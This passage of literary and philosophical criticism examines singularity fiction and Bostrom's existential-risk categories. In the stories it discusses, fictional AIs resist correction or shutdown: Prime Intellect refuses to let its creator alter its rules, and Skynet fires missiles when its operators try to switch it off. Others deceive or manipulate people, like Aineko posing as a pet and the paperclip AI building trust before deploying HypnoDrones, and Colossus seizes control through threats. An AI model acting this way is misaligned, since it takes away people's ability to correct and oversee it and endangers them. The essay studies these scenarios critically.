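Blumenthal's argument therefore shows that something extraordinary could have happened, but not that it was good, and the characters never find out. Vinge fully solves the murder but offers only a preferred guess about the disappearance. This is an honest way to write about a future the author cannot predict, because the book never describes what the vanished people became. But it leaves out what matters most to anyone asking whether acceleration ends badly.

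### Moving the event somewhere else

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge put the singularity in a different place instead of a different time. He told Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not gone through a singularity. A society able to travel between stars would presumably have built superhuman minds long before. But adventure stories about spaceships need human crews who matter. Walton, who thinks the singularity is "completely kooky", points out that Vinge had to work hard to avoid it because he believed in it.

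He solved this by letting the laws of physics vary across the galaxy. Near the centre are the Unthinking Depths, where only the simplest minds can work. Around them is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth and allows human intelligence but not true artificial intelligence or faster-than-light travel. Further out is the Beyond, where both are possible, and outside that is the Transcend, home to superintelligences that characters call Powers. A civilisation that reaches its singularity moves to the Transcend, where its activities mean nothing to anyone in the Beyond. Singularities therefore happen repeatedly while ordinary people go on trading and quarrelling a short distance away.

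The catastrophe begins when human researchers explore an ancient data archive just inside the Transcend and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. Readers never learn what the Blight thinks. They see the researchers realise their danger too late, and then see the Blight take over whole civilisations and seize their archives. A device that refugees smuggled out of the laboratory finally stops the Blight. Pham Nuwen, a human whom another Power rebuilt as its agent, sets it off using knowledge that this Power put into his mind as it died. The device pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, which destroys the Blight and thousands of civilisations, killing trillions.

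Vinge's plot fits the chess comparison. The humans cannot follow the contest between the Powers, but they can tell which side wants to enslave them, and that is enough to choose a side. However, the setting depends entirely on invented physics. Vinge told the science fiction convention Norwescon that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". *A Fire Upon the Deep* therefore gives no reason to think that a real singularity would leave ordinary people anywhere safe.

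### Watching from outside

Charles Stross took the hardest approach, telling a story that continues through the period of runaway progress. *Accelerando* (2005) collects nine stories about three generations of one family, first published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between 2001 and 2004. Short bulletins between the scenes report how much computing power the solar system contains.

An early bulletin in *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) sets out the arithmetic behind the novel's ending. The planets have a mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the critical threshold is one MIPS (a million instructions per second) per gram. Newborn babies and new microprocessors each add about 10^23 MIPS a day, but in ten months the microprocessors will be adding more. About ten years after that, the solar system will approach the threshold, followed by the singularity, "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating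 progress becomes meaningless".

These numbers require new computing power to double roughly every eight months. The bulletin attributes this growth to Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but at that rate the threshold would be about twenty-eight years away. Stross also gives no reason why one MIPS per gram should matter more than 0.5 or 2. As in Kurzweil's forecast, the date depends on a threshold the author chose.

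The pace increases with each part. The first part, "Slow Takeoff", covers about eight years in the life of Manfred Macx, who makes his living by giving ideas away. Change shows up in his daily life, where his suitcase can talk, he does business through a web of robot companies whose rules are computer code, and much of his memory is stored in equipment he wears. When a mugger steals the equipment, Manfred has to work out who he is and why he has come to Edinburgh. In the next part, "Point of Inflection", his daughter Amber and 62 others become software and fly to a star three light years away in a ship about the size of a Coke can. They end up inside a Matrioshka brain, a computer of nested shells built around a star, whose makers have disappeared.

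The third part is titled "Singularity", and the travellers are away for most of it. They come home to find people living on floating habitats in the atmosphere of Saturn while machine intelligences take apart the inner planets. In a speech from an early story, quoted in Call to Reason's *A Book*, a character complains that the solar system is "dumb all over" and wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars for computers. By the end, the machines are doing this. No human can compete in their economy, so Amber returns bankrupt. She campaigns for a mass escape and loses the election. Some people leave anyway, and the last story finds them centuries later near the distant star.

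The outcome of *Accelerando* is terrible for the rest of humanity, although readers can easily miss this amid the jokes. As Stross explained on his blog in 2013, most people die, and the machine intelligences, which the survivors call the Vile Offspring, bring them back in mutilated form. He compared human beings to the dodo, a slow and tasty resource, and blamed competition, which capitalism pushes so far that people can no longer take part. His explanation is much closer to Vinge's argument about competitive advantage than to a robot revolt, and it makes the book a rare singularity novel in which acceleration itself causes the harm.

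Stross revealed in a blog post that the point of view in *Accelerando* belongs to Aineko, the family's robot cat, which is really a vastly superintelligent AI. SF Encyclopedia is therefore only partly right to class the novel among stories that witness the event from outside, through characters who stay essentially human. Aineko has worked out that people are easier to manipulate if they think they are dealing with a pet. In the early chapters it purrs on a pillow and cares mainly about its power supply. Readers spend the whole book close to a superhuman mind but see only the cat, which is about as much as a person in that position could expect to see.

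### Stopping short, and choosing an odd witness

A writer can also end the story before the event arrives. Vinge did this in *Rainbows End* (2006), set in San Diego in 2025. Computers are everywhere, including in people's clothes, and Vinge leaves open whether a character called Rabbit is an artificial intelligence. This method keeps every character understandable, but Vinge told the science fiction trade magazine *Locus* that near-future novels are much harder to write than far-future ones, partly because real events can overtake them. Readers can now compare *Rainbows End* with the real 2025, which they cannot do with the far future of *Marooned in Realtime*, fifty million years ahead.

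Other writers pick a witness who is out of place. SF Encyclopedia lists stories told through animals, through people with learning disabilities, and through a far-future version of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Cory Doctorow and Stross, follows Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose most advanced possession is a bicycle. About a billion people remain on Earth, and everyone else has moved into computers built from dismantled moons and planets. Huw later testifies before a galactic tribunal that may decide to eliminate those who still have bodies. He understands little of what happens, so Doctorow and Stross need to explain only what he can take in, and they play most of it as comedy.

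Pawel Frelik, a scholar of American literature who reviewed the novel for the Los Angeles Review of Books, suspected that it uses comedy because suspense and drama work for human lives but not for a world in which people can adjust their own personalities with sliders. If so, the wall affects the form of these stories as well as their content, since a plot needs someone who can lose something.

### What the critics make of the wall

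The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that nobody can predict the course of history. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim that no predictor, whether a scientist or "a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. On this view, people have always faced a horizon like Vinge's, and superintelligent machines would face one too, because they could not know their own later discoveries in advance. Popper still thought that people could test limited social predictions, such as those of economics.

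He also distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. Announcing that a typhoon is coming is prophecy in his sense, while stating how strong a shelter must be to survive one is technological prediction, because it tells people what follows if they do something. Mark Silcox, in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, places the singularity on the border between the two, because its believers treat it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

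Vinge's essay contains both a technological prediction and a prophecy. The prediction is that progress will be much faster once minds smarter than ours drive it, and people can test this by building such minds. His claim that the singularity will happen if it can is prophecy, because it is a claim about what every government and company will choose to do for decades. The essay is much more persuasive about the technology than about what governments will do.

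Silcox then discusses Iain M. Banks's novels, in which machines called Minds run a comfortable galactic society, and Bruce Sterling's story "The Beautiful and the Sublime". He concludes that imagining life among superior AIs calls for even more scepticism than Popper had about how well people understand their own history. One possible reason is that Banks's Minds often steer human agents who do not know the whole plan, and people in that position can be wrong about why past events happened as well as what comes next.

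The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity has already happened. In a post on Bactra (2010), he lists features that people expect of it, such as vast inhuman networks that calculate endlessly, expand relentlessly and treat human beings as disposable. He finds them all in the market system and modern bureaucracies, and asks why science fiction keeps putting "a pale mirage" of the event in the future. His comparison suggests that a change nobody foresaw can still make sense afterwards, since historians have described the industrial age in great detail. But Vinge's wall depends on minds that people could not understand even in hindsight, whereas people ran the markets and offices, and Shalizi himself says that these networks are not intelligent in the way we are.

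Frelik is harsher about fiction. He writes that if nobody can reason past the wall, "each vision becomes as good as any other", so singularity stories may contain both the most and the least disciplined reasoning in the genre. The criticism fits some books, but it assumes that Vinge is right about the wall. Readers can still ask whether a story's use of energy is plausible, whether the machines' behaviour fits their aims, and whether the ending follows from what came before. *Accelerando* does better on those questions than *Marooned in Realtime*, which doesn't explain how anyone left.

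In his review of *Digital Rapture*, a 2012 anthology of singularity stories, Frelik was also surprised by how few of them felt truly strange. He was surest about Stross's "Nightfall", the chapter of *Accelerando* set inside the abandoned Matrioshka brain. The story is convincing partly because the superhuman builders are absent, so Stross never has to write dialogue for them.

In *Extreme Fabulations*, Steven Shaviro describes science fiction as "neither prophetic nor probabilistic". It turns a vague future into a story with characters who live through it. On this view, novelists who are content to invent don't need to predict the future, but the problem remains for Vinge and his readers, who wanted futures that could really happen.

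The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought writers would also lose the ability to warn people about particular disasters. Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, describes technology as a series of S-curves that start slowly, speed up and flatten out, with each new curve taking over before the old one has finished. If they arrive faster and faster, he writes, there is "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance", and only opacity is left. He is right about accidents in machines that nobody has imagined yet, but a writer can still give a warning without naming the machine. Stross warns against leaving everything to competition, and that warning makes sense without any knowledge of what the Vile Offspring are thinking.

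Broderick also gives a reason to distrust confident extrapolation. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an article in 1961 called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", and another in 1985 that said it still was. When Broderick asked him again in 1996, Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative!", although his projections had turned out to be wildly optimistic.

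## What exactly ends: extinction, replacement, transformation or collapse

A novelist who cannot describe life beyond the prediction horizon still has to decide what ends there. It could be people's lives, the human species, human control over events, civilisation, technical progress or the universe, and these need not end together. A war could kill most people but leave enough survivors to rebuild. Humanity could also die out without any killing if people stopped having children. The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* disagree about which kind of ending emptied the planet.

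Because people can lose control while everyone stays alive and comfortable, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. In extinction, every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead. In irreversible collapse, some people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose their influence over where civilisation is heading, with no realistic way to regain it, though they may live in prosperity. The paper also notes that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, which matters in two of the stories below.

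Progress can also end while humanity survives. Bostrom's example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which a stable world government keeps people contented and holds science back. At the other extreme, he mentions speculation that a particle accelerator might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble of total destruction that would spread at the speed of light. He adds that our best physical theories seem to rule this out.

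### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 catalogue sorts existential risks into four classes. Three of them depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society we might one day become, whose members would have far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class (2002) | Definition | Example | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life that began on Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose | Someone releases self-copying robots the size of bacteria, which eat the living world | Human extinction |
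| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | A world government makes itself safe from revolt and stops progress | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One mind copied into a computer improves itself faster than anyone else and imposes its own preferences | Flawed realisation |
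| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Competition favours colonists who spend all they have on sending out more colonists | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination |

The 2013 names come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The paper replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible.

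A disaster belongs in the table only if its damage is permanent, however many people it kills. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar far too high, because it puts enormous historical violence in a lesser category and because whole ways of being human can vanish without extinction. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. That answers the moral objection, but readers who learn to ask only whether humanity recovers may still stop asking what it lost.

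The classes also overlap. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek, because a machine that kills everyone is itself intelligent and began on Earth, so on a literal reading intelligent life from Earth has not died out. The 2013 paper addresses this by treating intelligence as necessary but not sufficient for a good future. Its example is machines that replace us but lack consciousness, whose world might be rich and capable but would have nobody to enjoy it.

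Bostrom accepts that this brings moral judgment into the definition. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a question of fact, but judging a future badly flawed requires a view of what is worth having. The review article *Extinction of the human species* briefly mentions flawed futures as "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". Fiction writers have been much more interested in them than in plain extinction.

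### Workers without needs, and a maker of paperclips

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, progress speeds up because artificial workers become cheap. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and spends ten years making a man who lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, thinks it absurd to make people more slowly than nature does. He redesigns the body and leaves out whatever a worker can do without, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Domin, the factory's general manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". As the play opens, he is answering an order for fifteen thousand robots. Ten years later, robots do the world's work, serve as its soldiers and far outnumber its people.

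This acceleration is in output rather than intelligence, since the robots never design better robots. It still takes control away from people, and that loss causes the ending, unlike in Campbell's story. By the second act, women have stopped having children because human labour no longer has any purpose. Then Dr Gall, the head of physiology, secretly changes the formula to please Helena Glory, a humanitarian who wants the robots to be more like people. He alters only a few hundred robots, but these lead a revolt in which the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works.

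Helena has burned the formula for making robots, and the best robots last about twenty years. Their machines now produce only "bloody chunks of meat", a line quoted in a commentary on Seton Hill University's website, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. A robot leader, Damon, lets Alquist dissect him alive to search for the lost secret. Humans and robots are both dying out, and neither can reproduce. In the epilogue Alquist finds two robots who have fallen in love, names them Adam and Eve, and sends them out into the world.

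Čapek does not show whether the pair can have children. If they cannot, the play ends in a bang, with extinction complete in about twenty years. If they can, intelligent life from Earth continues, and how we judge the ending depends on whether their descendants live well. The synopsis printed with the English version states without qualification that mankind is about to start afresh. But most robots would make poor heirs even if they could breed, because young Rossum removed the capacities that make a life worth living. The pair are the play's only hope because some of those capacities have reappeared in them.

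*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the American designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, offers no such hope. It is based on Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The player acts as the AI, starting with a button that makes one clip per click and using money from sales to buy clip-making machines. Reaching production targets earns the trust of the AI's human owners, which the player spends on processors and memory that lead to better machines. The AI also earns trust by curing cancer and bringing about world peace.

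Once the AI has enough trust, the player can release a fleet of "HypnoDrones". Customers, prices and demand then disappear from the screen, and all the matter on Earth becomes available for making clips. Self-copying probes go on to convert the rest of the universe, for a total of 30 septendecillion clips (3 followed by 55 zeros). Lantz never shows anyone dying. People just disappear from the quantities the player manages, which conveys the AI's indifference better than a massacre would.

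Misalignment also returns in a second form, when some of the probes drift from the original goal while copying themselves and the AI has to fight them. At the end, the leader of the drifted probes offers the AI a fresh start in another universe. If the player refuses, the AI takes its own equipment apart to make the last few clips. Until then, an intelligence from Earth has survived, so this is an existential catastrophe only under the "potential" half of Bostrom's definition. Once the last clips are made, the extinction half applies too.

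### Something greater, and no people

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) is harder to judge, because the beings that replace humanity may well be its superiors. It also fits the pattern of acceleration only loosely, because progress slows after aliens arrive. The novel opens with a race to launch rockets, which stops when enormous alien ships appear over the world's cities. *What the Devil?*, an essay from the Society for UAP Studies, which studies unexplained sightings in the sky, recounts how the alien Overlords abolish nuclear weapons and war. More than a century of peace and abundance follows, and art and science slowly lose their vitality. The Overlords came because of where human research was heading. Their leader, Karellen, eventually explains that physicists could only have ruined the Earth, while research into psychic powers could have done harm among the stars.

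The end begins when children develop powers that their parents cannot understand. The change spreads to almost every young child within days, and the Overlords move them all to a separate continent. Over the following decades, the children's faces grow alike and their minds merge. They then join the Overmind, a collective intelligence that grows by absorbing suitable species, and the Earth breaks up as they leave.

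The Overlords do not kill the parents, who live out their lives with no more children to raise. Some cannot bear it, and the artists' colony of New Athens destroys itself with an atomic bomb. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, humanity loses its ability to reproduce long before the last person dies. The last person is Jan Rodricks, who stowed away on an Overlord ship and comes home to find no other human adults left. He stays to describe the end.

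Whether this is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition depends on what being part of the Overmind is like, and Clarke gives very little evidence. Just before he dies, Rodricks senses a feeling of fulfilment and wonders whether he imagined it. The Overlords have served the Overmind for ages without understanding it, and can never join it. Clarke also included a note saying that the opinions in the book were not his own. The Society for UAP Studies essay uses the writer Ken Wilber's distinction between development that keeps what came before and development that deletes it. It concludes that the Overmind deletes us, because no individual viewpoint, memory or culture seems to survive. That is probably right given the evidence in the novel, although no character can confirm it.

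Much more survives in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985). Vergil Ulam, a biotechnologist, turns some of his own white blood cells into simple computers. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. Inside him the cells rewrite their own genes and become intelligent. This is the loop Good described, except that the designers are cells, which have very short generations. They improve his eyesight and posture, begin to rebuild him, and then spread, merging most of the living things in North America into a mass some seven thousand kilometres across. Ordinary matter cannot hold their civilisation for long, so it moves to a form of existence in which thought needs no physical body.

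The absorbed people go with the cells. The cells can talk to the people they live in and can store and copy those people's minds, so the human characters in Bear's final pages still remember their lives. He named the parts of the book after the stages of cell division, and the last part has the same name as the first. To a biologist, this suggests that the organism has reproduced rather than died.

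How many people died in *Blood Music* therefore depends on whether a copy of a person continues that person's life. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and that being strictly the same individual matters much less. On that view, the cells killed few of the people they absorbed, though they changed nearly everything about those people's lives. Someone who thinks a person is a living human animal would conclude that the cells killed everyone they absorbed and kept only very good records of them. Parfit's argument doesn't imply that the children who merge into the Overmind survive, because they lose their separate memories and characters as they merge.

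### Everyone lives

Almost nobody dies in the world of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that the American programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002. Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds a machine named Prime Intellect that has to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids it to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people, and the Third requires it to protect itself. Its ten million processors communicate faster than light through a newly discovered physical effect. When the company that paid for the machine plans to shut it down, Prime Intellect looks for a profitable use of the effect. In less than a minute it works out a new theory of physics and finds that it can move matter at will.

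Lawrence sees the danger and starts adding rules. The machine accepts a ban on altering people without their permission and a ban on reading their minds to predict their behaviour. It rejects a third, on using technology to change people's surroundings without permission, because it is already doing so. Less than two kilometres away a dying woman's heart has stopped, and the First Law compels the machine to act. Lawrence could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, but he chooses not to, a choice Williams describes as love mixed with vanity.

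The machine then abolishes death, disease and scarcity, and moves everyone into a world it runs, an event the characters call the Change. Williams's jacket copy describes a paradise where Caroline, the woman from the hospital, can have anything "except the sense that her life has meaning". For centuries she arranges to die violently for sport, and the machine always brings her back.

In a later chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence says that most people, unlike Caroline, are glad to be rid of pain and death. Others have turned themselves into animals or given up having bodies. Some have the machine stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never do anything else. So the Change is a shriek only if the lives of the contented majority have very little value, and the novel hardly describes those lives.

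In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel, Williams argues that power cannot make people happy, because happiness is a state and life is a process. He had watched expert card counters in casinos who were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. This is evidence that people can get bored of games they have mastered, but friendship, music and raising children do not obviously become boring in the same way, and people who never die could still face difficulty.

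He is more convincing on what went wrong technically. He writes that Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing his mistakes. After the Change, it refuses to let him alter its rules. Bostrom's definition of a flawed future requires that nobody can put it right later, and this refusal meets that condition whatever one thinks of Caroline's boredom. Prime Intellect also holds four hundred inhabited alien worlds in a stopped state and will not restart them because it fears the consequences. Bostrom's definition does not count this horror as a loss because it covers only intelligent life from Earth.

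### How an argument about humanity ends a world

The novel's final event is a philosophical argument. Prime Intellect divides the harm of acting by the harm of doing nothing, and it has to act when the ratio falls below one. The ratio for reversing the Change has been falling for nearly six hundred years, partly because the machine has no fixed test of who is human. As Lawrence explains it, a human being starts as a body and then becomes a mind that asks the machine to satisfy its desires.

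Caroline attacks that weak point when the ratio is 4.6. She tells the machine that she has not been human since the Change, because "to be a human being you have to have something to fight". She argues that people who live only for pleasure-centre stimulation are as good as dead, and that everyone will end up like them given enough time, so the Change will have killed more people than it saved. The ratio falls to 1.12. It drops to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees. He then asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centres, the ratio reaches 0.999, and the system crashes.

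Her claim that everyone will eventually succumb is true only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If each person had a fixed 1 per cent chance of succumbing every century, about 37 per cent would still be free after ten thousand years, and in the long run nobody would be. But if that chance halved every century, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however long people lived. Prime Intellect had already reduced the risk once, by putting time limits on the violent contracts that had produced one such case.

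Lawrence had warned Caroline that the machine could not undo the Change because there were not enough resources. The two of them wake in an empty world, apparently mortal, and find that another day of life is worth working for. Everyone else seems to be gone, including all the people who were glad to be rid of death. Williams also allows a reading in which the machine never broke down and the empty world is its latest attempt to give people what they really need. Either way, Caroline won by persuading the machine that people who had changed enough were already dead. This is a serious warning to anyone who counts transformation as extinction, because on that view killing the transformed people appears to do no harm.

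### Do worthy successors count as humanity's future?

Philosophers, like readers of these stories, disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for nonhuman successors to take our place. Bostrom argues that what we have reason to value is not the same thing as our biological species. He thinks it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants change so much that they can no longer interbreed with us, and that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe. Greaves and Ord also leave room for successors who are not human. Derek Shiller goes much further in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argues that we have strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He concludes that if we could make artificial beings whose lives would be far better than human lives, we should arrange for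 our own extinction so that they could have the Earth's resources.

Shiller's argument requires us to know that the new beings are conscious and that their lives go well. It also assumes that what matters is how much good there is, whoever enjoys it. Robert Adams rejected that assumption in 1989, in a passage Bostrom quotes. He thought ethics should start from a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes justice, knowledge, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. On this view, it matters how the future connects with the past, just as the shape of a life matters to the person living it. A brilliant civilisation with no links to ours would be good, but it would not continue anything of ours.

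Samuel Scheffler reached a related conclusion in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagined people learning that no more children will ever be born, though everyone now alive will live a normal lifespan. He thought much of what they did, from cancer research to writing novels, would come to seem pointless to them. Clarke's adults are in nearly that position, and the bomb at New Athens is an extreme version of the reaction Scheffler expected. Their children live on in a sense, but that seems to console hardly any of them, which suggests that people want heirs they can recognise.

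The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to human beings simply because they are human. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006) he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?" He did not see siding with humans as a bias like racism, because our ideas of what is good come from human life and there is no neutral cosmic standpoint from which to overrule them. His example works well for invaders like Campbell's, but less well for *Childhood's End*, where the beings that replace us are the characters' own children, so the characters have reason to be loyal to both sides.

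Part of the disagreement is only about words. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and that an event can be a monstrous crime without being one. If machines murdered every human being and then flourished for a billion years, a defender of successors could call the murders the worst crime in history and still deny that the future was lost. The two sides disagree in substance about whether those billion years would make up for any of the killing. Shiller's reasoning implies that they could. Adams can reply that the machines' flourishing would be the murderers' achievement, and that his idea of a shared project gives us no stake in it.

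Bostrom describes a reliable genie who grants humanity any future it asks for, and points out that even a unanimous humanity could choose badly. One could also claim that a change humanity did not choose is a catastrophe however well it turns out. That is a stronger objection to the changes in these five plots, because humanity doesn't agree to what happens in any of them. One engineer, one biologist, one programmer, a committee of aliens or a piece of software decides for everyone. Some characters in *Accelerando* do choose to leave their bodies, but under heavy economic pressure. A story in which people freely voted to be replaced by their betters would be a much harder test of the views of Adams and Bernard Williams, but none of the five is such a story.

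The two positions also need different evidence. Judging whether the Overmind is a worthy successor requires knowing what happens inside it, which Vinge thought no one before the singularity could know. The events up to the ending are enough to show that human beings and human choice are gone, so that judgment is easier to reach, though not more likely to be right.

Bostrom offers some common ground by arguing that, because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should protect our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. On that argument, an irreversible merger with something nobody understands would be reckless, even for someone who hopes the Overmind is wonderful. Bostrom would accept a slow change that people could stop or reverse, and Adams probably would too, since the links with the past would remain at every step.

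The table applies both standards to the five works, with separate rows for the two endings of Roger Williams's novel.

| Work | Cause of acceleration | What ends | What remains | Existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition? | Catastrophe if human beings or human choice must survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Ever cheaper artificial workers | Every human life but one | Robots that wear out within about twenty years, and one pair who may have children | Yes, unless the pair founds a line whose lives go well | Yes |
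| *Childhood's End* | Weapons and psychic research, which bring the Overlords | Human births, the species, separate minds and the Earth | The Overmind | Undecided, because nobody knows what the Overmind's existence is like | Yes |
| *Blood Music* | Cells that redesign themselves | Human bodies and ordinary life for everyone the cells absorb | The cells and the human minds stored in them | Probably not, if the stored people live well | Yes for choice; for human beings, it depends on whether a copy is a survivor |
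| *Prime Intellect*, the Change | A machine that masters physics in under a minute | Death, scarcity, human control and four hundred alien worlds | Everyone, immortal | Disputed: the flaws are permanent, but most people are glad of the Change | Yes for choice, no for human lives |
| *Prime Intellect*, the crash | The same machine, after Caroline's argument | Apparently everyone except two people | Two mortals in an empty world, or a simulation of one | Very probably, since two people are a slender basis for recovery | Yes, unless the world is simulated and the others are still alive |
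| *Universal Paperclips* | Clips that pay for better ways to make clips | Humanity, then all other life and matter | Paperclips | Yes | Yes |

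## What an ending does for a story about progress

Čapek, Clarke, Bear, Williams and Lantz each had to choose when the growth in their stories would stop, because nothing in the growth itself determines that. In *The Sense of an Ending*, the British critic Frank Kermode (1967) offered an explanation of why people want such a stopping point. Everyone is born "in the middest", as he put it, partway through a history that began long before them and will continue without them. He argued that because nobody remembers the beginning of the world or can be sure of seeing its end, people imagine both, and the imagined end gives meaning to the years between. He thought the end of the world in such stories also stands for the storyteller's own death.

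His smallest example is a clock. It makes the same sound over and over, but people hear "tick" and then "tock", so the time between the two has a start and a finish. Goodreads' *The Sense of an Ending Quotes* includes the line "Tick is a humble genesis, tock a feeble apocalypse". His largest example is the Bible, which opens with the creation and closes with a vision of the last days, so a believer can ask how any event in between leads to the end.

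People often keep believing in an ending of this kind after its predicted date has passed. When the world outlasted the year 1000, some decided they should have counted from Christ's death and moved the date to 1033. Followers of Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202, expected the Antichrist in 1260 and identified him as the emperor Frederick II. Frederick died in 1250, but the speculation continued. In the twentieth century the sociologist Leon Festinger sent students to join a sect that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a cataclysm. The day passed, and most of the members soon had a new calculation. Kermode concluded that an apocalypse can be "disconfirmed without being discredited", because people give up the date but keep the pattern. He chose his cases to make the point, however, and he also mentions scholars who think such a disappointment drove many Christians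 out of the second-century church.

Technical progress fits a story's need for an ending badly, because it has no natural stopping place. Lives and wars end, but an exponential curve looks the same in every decade apart from its scale. Some growth is faster than exponential and still never becomes infinite, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* demonstrates for machines that design better machines. The outcome depends on the generation time, which is how long a machine takes to design and build its successor. If that is never less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and 365 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. Even if the rounds shorten fast enough for the formula to reach infinity on a particular date, that date only marks where the formula fails, so the storyteller has to bring in an ending from elsewhere.

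People can also do without an ending and treat the change as permanent. Kermode traced this habit to Joachim, who defined a period of transition just before the end. Kermode thought modern people had stretched that period into an age of its own, so that an "age of perpetual transition" in technology becomes an age of perpetual crisis in morals and politics. Sam Altman's singularity without a tipping point is a good example, since it keeps the sense of crisis but has no final event.

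### Closure, warning, judgement and release

The most obvious thing an ending provides is closure, meaning that the story's question has an answer and nothing remains to happen. *Universal Paperclips* needed closure more than most works, because games about ever-growing numbers often have no end. In *Cookie Clicker* (2013), the total keeps rising for as long as the player watches. Lantz made the supply of matter in *Universal Paperclips* finite, so a player who turns down the offer of a new universe eventually runs out of things to turn into clips, and the game stops. The premise itself produces the ending, which is rare.

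A story about catastrophe works as a warning when somebody in it could have decided differently. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives an automated defence system control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, the two merge, and the merged machine rules by threatening to fire the missiles. The story is useful as a warning because the fatal mistake comes at the start, before anyone knows how clever the machine is. But audiences sometimes side with the machine. Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, describes sitting among young people who gleefully cheered for the killer robot in *The Terminator* (1984).

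Some endings condemn what people are already doing. When the robots besiege the factory in *R.U.R.*, Alquist blames everyone in the room, himself included, for what they did in the name of profit and progress. Nobody has ever made a worker from old Rossum's substance, but the charge still applies to any employer who thinks the best worker is the one with the fewest needs. Unlike a warning, which loses its point if the danger was never real, this kind of judgement doesn't depend on the forecast coming true.

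Finally, an ending spares the writer from having to describe what comes after, a difficulty Vinge called a wall. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an artificial intelligence hires a hacker to help it merge illegally with its twin. They succeed a few pages before the end. The new mind speaks to the hacker briefly, telling him that things are still things and that it has found another of its kind in a distant star system. Then he goes back to work, and Gibson never has to show what such a mind does.

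Writers often use the same release earlier in the plot, where it does more damage. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* argues that science fiction authors tend to skip the birth of the machine mind. In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), the artificial mind is a scrap of a cancelled government security program that somebody forgot to delete. It "slowly grew" for years, unobserved, and the explanation takes a few paragraphs. The article's criticism of the stories is still fair, although its wider case against AI has aged badly. It assumed that researchers could only build specialised systems, and single models now write software, poetry and proofs. Skipping the birth damages a plot's argument in a way that skipping the aftermath does not, because everything else in the plot depends on that step.

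### Two endings for *Terminator 2*

James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) shows how these purposes can conflict, because Cameron filmed two endings. In the film's future, the United States puts a computer called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. According to the dialogue in Garden of Memory (2025), Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware about twenty-five days after its operators turn it on, and they panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia so that Russia's counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die on 29 August 1997, and the survivors fight a war against the machines.

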